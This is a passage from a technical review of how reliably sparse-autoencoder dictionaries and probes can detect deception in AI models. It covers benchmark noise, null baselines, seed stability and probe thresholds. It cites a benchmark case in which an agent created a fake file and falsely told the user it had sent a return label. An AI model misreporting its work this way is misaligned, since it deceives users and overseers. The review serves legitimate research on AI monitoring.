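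Kroonen AI's card describes training thoroughly, giving the data, optimiser, batch size, number of steps and GPU. The figures are consistent, since 12,208 steps of 4,096 activations make the stated 50 million tokens. But the only score it reports is the final training loss, and it omits the average number of active latents, so a reader can't tell from the card how sparse the autoencoder is.

### Uncertainty and baselines

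Unlike most releases, Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries trained from other random seeds. McDougall and colleagues provide these for one combination of width and sparsity in many groups of dictionaries. Outsiders can download them and measure how much the latents depend on the seed. The paper doesn't report that measurement, so for now each user has to make it.

Kroonen AI trained one dictionary on the original Qwen model and another on a version fine-tuned to have a personality. Its main reported finding is that some latents exist only for the fine-tuned version. The company released only the original model's dictionary, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Even with both dictionaries, a reader would want a third, trained on the original model from a different seed, to see how many latents differ by chance.

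Some releases include good baselines. The maker of *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* wanted latents that help a small draft model guess the large model's next tokens. Masking 1,000 latents chosen for their link to code reduced acceptance of those guesses by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect. Deng and colleagues also show a random latent alongside the one they link to repetitive text. But for the toxicity classifier, they don't report how an ordinary probe would do on the same texts, which a user would want to know when choosing between the two.

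Uncertainty matters most in an experiment where Deng and colleagues used latents to generate safety training data. They fine-tuned a model on 4,000 real safety examples plus 4,000 synthetic ones. "Safety accuracy" was 77.75% when the synthetic examples targeted latents that the existing data had missed, and 72% when they were untargeted. Deng and colleagues highlight only this combined figure, but their table also shows that, with targeting, refusals of harmless requests fell from 36% to 20.5% while successful attacks rose from 20% to 24%.

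Deng and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used. Every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which would fit 200 prompts of each kind. If so, the rise in successful attacks is eight prompts and could easily be due to chance, while the fall in refusals is too large for that. The targeted data seems to have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests, with no detectable improvement against attacks. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the separate rates as well as the total.

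### Failures

Deng and colleagues also report ideas that didn't work. They first tried steering a model towards better answers during reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent. Steering the model towards bad answers that it could learn to avoid worked better.

Another of their failures is more relevant to safety claims. They looked for latents responsible for a model getting stuck in endless repetition, and expected ordinary repetition to use different ones. The latents they found also fired when the model repeated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice test, so they decided not to train the model to suppress them. A latent labelled "deception" could likewise fire on novels or discussions of fraud. Users would only find out if someone tested it on such texts and published the result.

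Small releases can disclose flaws just as openly. According to *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, a hobbyist's set of dictionaries, its maker renamed the repository during training, which caused a faulty restart and left layer 17 well outside the expected range of accuracy. The card for *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* reports that the main version reconstructs the model's reasoning text worse than an earlier version did. This matters to anyone planning to monitor reasoning, but the card doesn't define the score behind the comparison.

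McDougall and colleagues mention methods they tried and dropped. For instance, they initialized some multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, and found that many of the latents represented roughly the same concept. None of the four releases lists a concept for which the makers searched and found no good latent. Failures of this kind would be the most valuable ones to publish for evaluating an absence claim.

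### Search

Two dictionaries for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B illustrate how a search can affect what gets published. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* has the best score "in our zoo" on one test of its labels, 0.799. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* scores 0.786 on that test but has the best reconstruction among the makers' dictionaries of its type. Readers can infer from the word "zoo" that there were others, but not how many, and without an estimate of the noise they can't tell whether the difference of 0.013 is meaningful.

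The headline F1 for Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier also comes from a search over layers. Deng and colleagues picked the best layer using the same texts on which they report the score, which tends to inflate it. They then checked a rule that picks a layer from the discovery data alone, and it usually chose the best layer or one very close to it. This is good evidence that the search inflated the score only a little, and users could follow the same rule.

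Users of Gemma Scope 2 do much of the searching themselves, because McDougall and colleagues published a grid of dictionaries instead of a single best one. Every model has twelve residual-stream dictionaries at each of four layers, covering four widths and three levels of sparsity. This makes it much harder for a maker to hide poor results, but it also lets a user search 48 dictionaries for one model, with nearly 17 million latents in total. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier, about 1,700 of those latents would look suspicious by chance, and only the user can disclose how many they examined.

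The grid doesn't cover every choice, either. The paper gives the final values of settings such as learning rate and batch size, but not the other values the team tried. It also omits the strength of an "aggressive" penalty on latents that fire too often. Repeating the training would be difficult in any case, because the training data for both Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope is proprietary, according to He and colleagues. They trained their own dictionaries on a public dataset partly for this reason.

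### Intended use

Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to audit AI agents and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper. They list as open problems whether dictionaries can verify that a model isn't planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals, how much dictionaries miss, and how they compare with simple baselines. By the time *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* was published, the team had made basic research on such tools a lower priority.

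A company that cites Gemma Scope 2 for an absence claim would therefore be assuming an answer to a question that its makers consider open. The paper mentions among its research ideas that dictionaries miss some features completely, but the model card, where users look for advice on choosing a dictionary, doesn't repeat this.

Qwen's card bans several uses of the models, including producing pornographic or violent content. A reviewer would also need guidance on which conclusions the dictionaries can support, and for most safety purposes there is none. Deng and colleagues suggest monitoring for deception and hidden objectives as future work.

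### Missing information and missing tests

Information missing from one document may be available in another. The Qwen-Scope report doesn't say how much data was used to train the dictionaries, but Alibaba Cloud's announcement gives the figure as 0.5 billion tokens. The exact sparsity of each Gemma Scope 2 dictionary is in a settings file that comes with it. The page for *REINS SAE*, another set of dictionaries, offers "checkpoint weights only" and directs users to a separate code repository for the evaluation protocol.

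A missing false-positive rate could mean that nobody measured it, or that the makers measured it and left it out because they found it uninteresting or embarrassing. The documents don't show which, so the gaps above are not evidence of bad conduct. But for the safety case, an unpublished test is not much better than no test, because the reviewer can't use it. Publishing a number also doesn't show that the maker calculated it correctly.

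### Probes and circuits

Published probes are harder to find than dictionaries. One example is *Template lens*, a set of probes for Qwen3.6-27B. Each probe is a direction calculated to separate activations where the model is about to say a particular word from its average activations. Its makers tried the method on 12 words, then released probes for 175 words related to deception, with a calibrated way of reading the scores. A model can be about to write "lie" in an honest sentence, and it can mislead a customer without using any of the 175 words, so a user would have to test separately whether high scores go with deception.

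The closest thing to a ready-made circuit release may be the demo accompanying Gemma Scope 2, in which McDougall and colleagues present safety-relevant features and circuits in Gemma 3. Most other circuits appear as findings in research papers, so it matters how those papers report them.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that such papers leave out their identification assumptions, the conditions on which a causal conclusion depends. If patching one component changes a model's answer, that component can affect the answer. To conclude that the model normally produces the answer this way, researchers must also assume that the patch didn't activate a pathway that is usually idle. With dictionaries, they must assume that the learned directions are the ones the model uses. Changing the model's behaviour by steering with a latent doesn't test that assumption.

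Lin and Liu describe one case where the problem came to light. Researchers changed a model's activations along a direction that they thought carried a particular feature, and got the behaviour they expected. A direction at right angles to it produced the same behaviour, so the effect, though real, wasn't specific to the supposed feature.

### The audit of papers

To find out how common such omissions are, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers chosen to cover different methods. One coder rated each paper on four dimensions. Two other people then independently rated thirty papers with the same scheme.

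| Dimension | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty papers, agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---:|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal with no stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% (0.56) |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 partial, 4 none | 57% (0.26) |
| A test that could prove the claim wrong | 0 full, 3 partial, 7 none | 77% (0.52) |
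| A validation score in place of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% (0.43) |

The coders found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the thirty papers. They judged that 19 to 26 papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of assumptions. The count is 19 if disagreements are settled in the papers' favour and 26 if they are settled against them. Even on the lenient count, all six dictionary papers did this, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that patching researchers have become more careful because others have published so much about the method's pitfalls.

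These numbers should be treated with a lot of caution because the coders often disagreed about identification assumptions. They agreed 57% of the time, when chance alone would have given about 42%. When another person recoded the thirty papers, the kappa with the settled ratings on that dimension was 0.08, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. That's possible, but a vague coding scheme would have produced the same disagreement.

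A more serious problem is that the coders saw only the title, abstract, method, venue and year of each of the thirty papers. They couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so the result of 0 out of 30 was close to inevitable. Lin and Liu call it their robust finding, but it provides almost no evidence about the papers' main texts.

The ten-paper audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main texts. It found no dedicated section on assumptions, but if those ten papers had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one. Six of the ten also discussed their assumptions in part. Interpretability papers probably rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but nobody knows how often they leave them out altogether. As Lin and Liu point out, their argument doesn't depend on the answer, because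 a causal conclusion needs its assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

### The proposed protocol and its critics

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, and explain why each is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
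4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

One example applies the protocol to "Interpretability in the Wild", a well-known 2023 paper on a circuit in the small language model GPT-2. The circuit helps the model work out which of two people a sentence is about to name. The protocol would have required the paper to state three assumptions and test the first two: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the paper's score captures the behaviour.

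One objection to the protocol is that interpretability is engineering, and engineers care about what works. Lin and Liu reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by describing their results more modestly. This is reasonable for research papers but would help less in a safety case, because a company that claims to have disabled a behaviour is making a causal claim whatever words it uses.

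Another objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu answer that they don't impose a theory of causation and only ask authors to write down what their experiments already assume. This seems right, and the case of the two directions suggests that waiting can also cause problems.

The objection that authors will paste in boilerplate is harder to answer. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method. Templates could easily make the problem worse, since an author who can copy a list of assumptions doesn't have to think about them. The fourth requirement offers some protection, because nobody can copy a test result for a circuit they have just found. But an author can also meet it by only stating what would count against an assumption, and could copy that statement too.

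## Experiments on dictionaries: which scores can be trusted

A score only helps a reviewer if a worse dictionary would have got a lower one. Researchers have tested whether this holds for the usual scores, and for several of them it often doesn't. The broadest test is an audit of *SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite of benchmarks for dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its evaluations, two of which are versions of sparse probing:

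- Sparse probing finds the few latents that best predict a label, such as a text's language, and measures how well a classifier does with only those. The original version uses 5 datasets and a newer one uses 113.
- Automatic labelling is the kind of label test used on Gemma Scope 2, in which a language model predicts from a latent's label where it fires.
- RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.
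- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a probe that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender instead of profession, and measures how far deleting $N$ latents corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting $N$ latents damages the probe for one class and spares the probes for the others.

### Noise in the benchmark

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on a single dictionary of about 65,000 latents from the first Gemma Scope. The dictionary never changed, so any spread in the scores is noise. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the five scores. If somebody then scores two dictionaries once each, the gap between them is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

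$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Evaluation | Mean score | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
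| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP, one dictionary would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to show a real difference. Automatic labelling scores are much less noisy, but the difference needed is still larger than the 0.013 gap between the label scores of the two Qwen3-8B dictionaries discussed earlier. If their test was about as noisy as SAEBench's, that gap could be due to chance. Publishers could prevent this confusion by running each evaluation several times and reporting the spread. They would need to do this for their own dictionary, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four dictionaries that Chanin checked.

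### Scores that fall as training proceeds

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four quite different dictionaries and scored them at 28 points during training. With $N = 500$, both SCR and TPP got worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is best. At the standard setting of $N = 10$, SCR still fell for two of the four. Publishing scores from an early snapshot next to the final ones, at more than one value of $N$, would have exposed this problem.

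The harder test used four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, each trained from three seeds. Makers face a similar comparison when they choose which version to release. The variants could be confidently distinguished on only 7 of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine of the other metrics, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. So when a publisher calls one of several similar dictionaries the best, the reviewer needs the scores for every seed, because the dictionary's advantage may come mostly from the seed.

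Finally, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and measured how well 35 trained dictionaries had recovered them. Sparse probing tracked true recovery reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on features within the dictionaries' range. TPP's correlation was about zero at $N = 10$. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones at $N = 10$, and at $N = 500$ better dictionaries tended to score lower. Chanin recommends abandoning both TPP and SCR, which seems right. Automatic labelling and RAVEL need real language, so this test could not cover them.

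Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real dictionary, so that each latent fired exactly as before but had another latent's direction. The sparse probing score barely changed (0.858 to 0.857) and the labelling score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two scores only test when latents fire, so a company that plans to suppress a behaviour by steering along a latent's direction needs a score from an intervention, such as RAVEL's.

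### Null baselines

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes a routine check. The researcher runs the method on the real model, then on $B$ versions with nothing to find, such as copies with random weights, and computes

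$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold. In one of the paper's experiments, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. None of them was distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. This is probably because the words themselves reveal much of the answer and even random layers preserve some of that information.

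For dictionaries, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on both the real models and models with randomised weights. The two kinds of dictionary got similar labelling and reconstruction scores in many settings. As a control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector for each token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Labelling scores then fell to near chance, so the test can fail when the input has no structure.

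The similarity was weaker in small models, where labels for the randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also found that the variety of tokens on which a latent fires did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In the trained models this variety grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens.

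If a null baseline matches the real score, the score can't separate a good dictionary from one with nothing to find, though the dictionary may still be good. The score is about as likely either way (a multiplier near 1, in the terms used earlier for a probe's flags), so it should hardly change a reviewer's mind. A high labelling score, for example, might only mean that the latents track particular words, which the publisher could show by printing the null's score next to the real one. In Chanin's audit, a dictionary with random weights scored 0.694 on labelling, against 0.790 for the real one. The real dictionary's lead over the random one is 0.096, but readers who compare it with a coin flip's 0.5 will see a lead of 0.290, about three times as large.

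### Half-random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised part of the dictionary. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

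Their conclusion that these baselines match fully trained dictionaries on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing is too broad. The version with a frozen decoder tied with the trained dictionary in one sparse probing comparison, at 0.70, but it explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for a fully trained dictionary, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, against roughly 0.73. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which explained 79% of the variance, had a labelling score of 0.88 against 0.90, and did as well as the fully trained dictionary or better on RAVEL.

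The soft-frozen version isn't very random. The activations in the main experiment have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. The soft-frozen version can therefore learn a lot, and its good scores are only weak evidence that random dictionaries score well on these metrics. The sparse probing result is stronger evidence. Among 73,728 latents, some will line up with a simple concept by chance, so a publisher who reports a sparse probing score should also report the score for a frozen dictionary of the same width.

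Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. Four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Real features are presumably not independent random directions, so these percentages may not apply to real models. But the pattern is worrying for claims that a feature such as deception is absent, because deception is hopefully rare in the training text. Since explained variance doesn't show whether a dictionary misses rare features, it would help if its maker listed the rare concepts they searched for and the results.

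### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries shared just 30% of their latents. If a latent for deception appears in 30% of runs, a downloaded dictionary probably lacks it, and a user who finds no such latent has learned little about the model.

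Later work shows which latents tend to be unstable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs. A latent counted as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or almost none, with an average of 75%. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and deleting them did little harm to the model's predictions. Together they still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but different seeds divided that region up differently. The stability of a latent for deception would have to be checked, because such a latent would be abstract, which suggests stability,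 but also rare, which suggests instability.

The settings used to train a dictionary also matter a lot. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest Pythia model, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256, where most latents hardly fired.

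Measuring stability directly requires training extra dictionaries, which takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues instead used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the researchers. The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the AUROC to 0.772. A publisher could therefore report an estimated stability for every latent with little extra compute, ideally training a second seed to check the estimates.

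### Important latents that don't recur

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the most important latents are the reliable ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a large exception. They ranked latents by how much deleting each one hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. About 27 of 50 randomly picked latents had no match.

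This happens because some models produce a few enormous activations, so one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. A dictionary can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination varies with the training seed. These latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary but dominate the top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, important latents were slightly more reproducible than others, so the two papers don't really conflict. But people often choose latents from the top of such a ranking, where many don't reproduce across seeds.

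The same direction also inflates explained variance. Let $w$ be its share of the total variance. If the dictionary copies it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share of everything else}.$$

With $w = 0.999$, a dictionary that misses a third of everything outside the dominant direction still explains 99.97% overall. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B almost match this example, explaining 99.96% overall while missing 33% of the rest. The effect is much milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. The two Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan tested also didn't have the problem with important latents. Publishers can address the inflated overall score by reporting $w$ and a second score that excludes the dominant direction.

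### Missed cases

Even a stable latent with an accurate label can miss cases that the label covers. One cause is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. A text about algebra should activate both, but training rewards using fewer latents. Training can therefore build the mathematics direction into the algebra latent, so that the mathematics latent does not fire on algebra. SAEBench gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who inspects only the texts where the latent fires will not see the words it misses.

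*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured how well Gemma Scope's latents identify first letters. Results varied widely between dictionaries, and those with few active latents tended to miss cases while those with many tended to give false positives. Tuning the dictionaries' settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. First letters are convenient to test because a computer can label every word correctly, but nobody has such labels for deception. A "deception" latent could fail to activate on lies about refunds because a refund latent has absorbed them.

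Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases of any kind. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

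With ten texts per latent, some of the 82 latents may have scored low by chance, since a latent that fires on 80% of such texts has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23. The new texts don't seem to be at fault either. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

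The figure of about 6% of well-labelled latents may understate the problem, because the test was lenient in two ways. Tian and colleagues first excluded 79% of the latents they had sampled because they fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened examples. They also based the new texts on examples that the latent had already fired on. A "deception" latent whose examples all involve card games could therefore pass the test perfectly and still not fire on any deceptive email. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, so a user who picks the widest one for its detail may lose coverage.

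Readers can assess an absence claim only if they know each recommended latent's false-positive rate and its sensitivity on labelled texts collected without looking at the latent. Without those numbers, the label only describes what the latent has been seen to detect.

### Automatic labels

Besides the problems with null baselines, labelling scores also depend on how the evaluation is set up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) kept the dictionary fixed and changed the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the labels, or the labels' wording. Together, these choices changed four common labelling scores more than switching to a different type of dictionary did. For one of the scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7%.

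Averages can still be useful. Chanin's labelling score, averaged over 1,000 latents, had a standard deviation of only 0.004, because errors on individual latents mostly cancel out. The scores of individual latents are much less reliable. For three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring latents under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A safety case usually rests on a handful of latents, so it shouldn't rely on the average over the dictionary. The publisher should name the text collection, the labelling model and the number of draws, and give the spread of scores for any latent they recommend.

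Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that some test items can be answered correctly without the label. The website Neuronpedia stores label tests in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In 91% of the examples that activate a latent, the strongest activation is exactly in the middle of the excerpt. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got 97.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of example, while the language models got 83.8%. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, partly by guessing. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on the guess, and it got 96.9%.

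The language models may not have used these shortcuts. In the few items where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Heap and colleagues used the same kind of test, and their scrambled control scored near chance, which would be unlikely if the marks alone decided the answers. The published scores may well be roughly right, but nobody could have known that from the scores alone. Chen proposes reporting the score of the best rule that doesn't use the label. Shuffling the labels between latents is another good check. On excerpts cut at random positions, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

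### Dictionaries against simple baselines

If a company already knows which concept it is worried about, it can collect examples and train an ordinary probe, such as a logistic regression on the model's activations. *A is for Absorption* found that no Gemma Scope dictionary it tested identified first letters as well as such a probe. Chanin summarises three comparisons from 2025 with similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on dictionaries did worse than logistic regression even in conditions that might have favoured them, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training ones. Wu and colleagues found that steering with a dictionary worked less well than prompting or using the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts. Google DeepMind reported similar results for probing on a safety-relevant task.

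These results count against using a dictionary as a detector for a known concept. They matter less for discovery, where nobody has the labels needed to train a supervised probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. A latent that misses half the cases can still be valuable as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers then test them with another method.

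Dictionaries have also improved since those comparisons. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the stable latents from several runs into a new dictionary, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. A new dictionary therefore may not have the faults of the old ones. But a latent can recur in every run and still be a worse detector than a probe, so a publisher who recommends a latent for detecting deception should report how well logistic regression does on the same texts.

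## Experiments on probes: thresholds, rare events and new settings

Ordinary probes usually beat dictionary latents at detecting a known behaviour, and their published scores often look excellent. One probe in *AgentDecept*, designed to detect false reports by AI agents, has an AUROC of 0.979, but that figure alone doesn't show how many deceptive runs the probe would catch in use.

### One AUROC, three thresholds

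The agents in AgentDecept do everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a broken file or a notice that threatens their future use. One agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created its own text file with the original filename, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

The probe for explicit false claims had a test set of 37 positive and 295 negative runs. A broader detector adds probes for concealment and evasive wording, and raises an alarm if any probe does.

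| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with false claims caught (of 37) | Runs with any deception caught (of 39) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

AUROC hides these differences because it weights all false-positive rates equally. It is the area under a curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate, and rates below 2% make up only a fiftieth of the curve's width. A probe that caught no positives at false-positive rates below 2% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98, slightly higher than this probe's.

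The sample is also small. The 56.8% is 21 of 37 runs, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 41% to 71%. Even the perfect result at the 5% setting is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, by the bound for zero misses. At the 2% setting, the broader detector catches only 14 runs, presumably because its three probes share one allowance of false alarms. Publishers should therefore report the counts of caught and missed cases at several thresholds, including the one they recommend, much as guidelines for medical diagnostic tests recommend a table of counts.

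### Turns, runs and tokens

The two rates in that table count different units. Sensitivity is per run, while the false-positive rate is per neutral turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, and a single flagged turn is enough to flag a run. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 28% of honest runs:

$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28.$$

The real share must be much lower, assuming that the AUROC compares whole runs, as it seems to. At the 2% setting the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive runs, and every honest run it flags ranks above all of those. If it flags a share $f$ of honest runs, at least $0.432f$ of all pairs are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% are, so

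$$f \leq \frac{0.021}{0.432} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold came from a different source. Readers shouldn't have to infer this. The publisher can name the unit of each rate and also report both rates for the unit that users will act on, usually a whole conversation or run.

Setting a probe's threshold on the wrong unit can change a headline result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their deception probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could match this figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code used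 the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies, which raised its miss rate from 4% to about 27%. Cooney and colleagues could find the error because the original team had published its code, so a probe release should include the script that sets the threshold.

### Rare events

Now take an invented probe with both rates in one unit. It catches 60% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, a million conversations contain 1,000 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches 600. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 600 of its 10,590 alarms are real, or about 6%. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of conversations that are deceptive, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

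$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Deceptive conversations | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

Test sets usually contain far more deception than ordinary use does. About 11% of the runs in AgentDecept's probe test are positive, and at that rate, 88% of the hypothetical probe's alarms would be real. The rate of deception also varies between models. Under AgentDecept's pressures, the benchmark's judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 runs and in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Publishers can't know the rate in a user's conversations, so they should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately and let users apply their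 own estimate of how common deception is.

A probe can still be useful when 94% of its flags are false. A flag from this probe multiplies the odds of deception by 60. A company that reviewed every flagged conversation would read about 1% of the total and, if its review were reliable, find 60% of the deceptive ones. The probe gives little support to a claim that deception is absent, because it misses the other 400 deceptive conversations.

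If one conversation in a thousand is dishonest, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half the alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low takes around 5,000 honest conversations with no false alarms. A test on 295 honest cases with no false alarms only shows that the rate is below about 1%. The rate also depends on the kind of honest text, since a probe may pass ordinary questions and flag fiction. A reported false-positive rate should therefore include the number of honest cases tested and a description of them.

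### Where the labels come from

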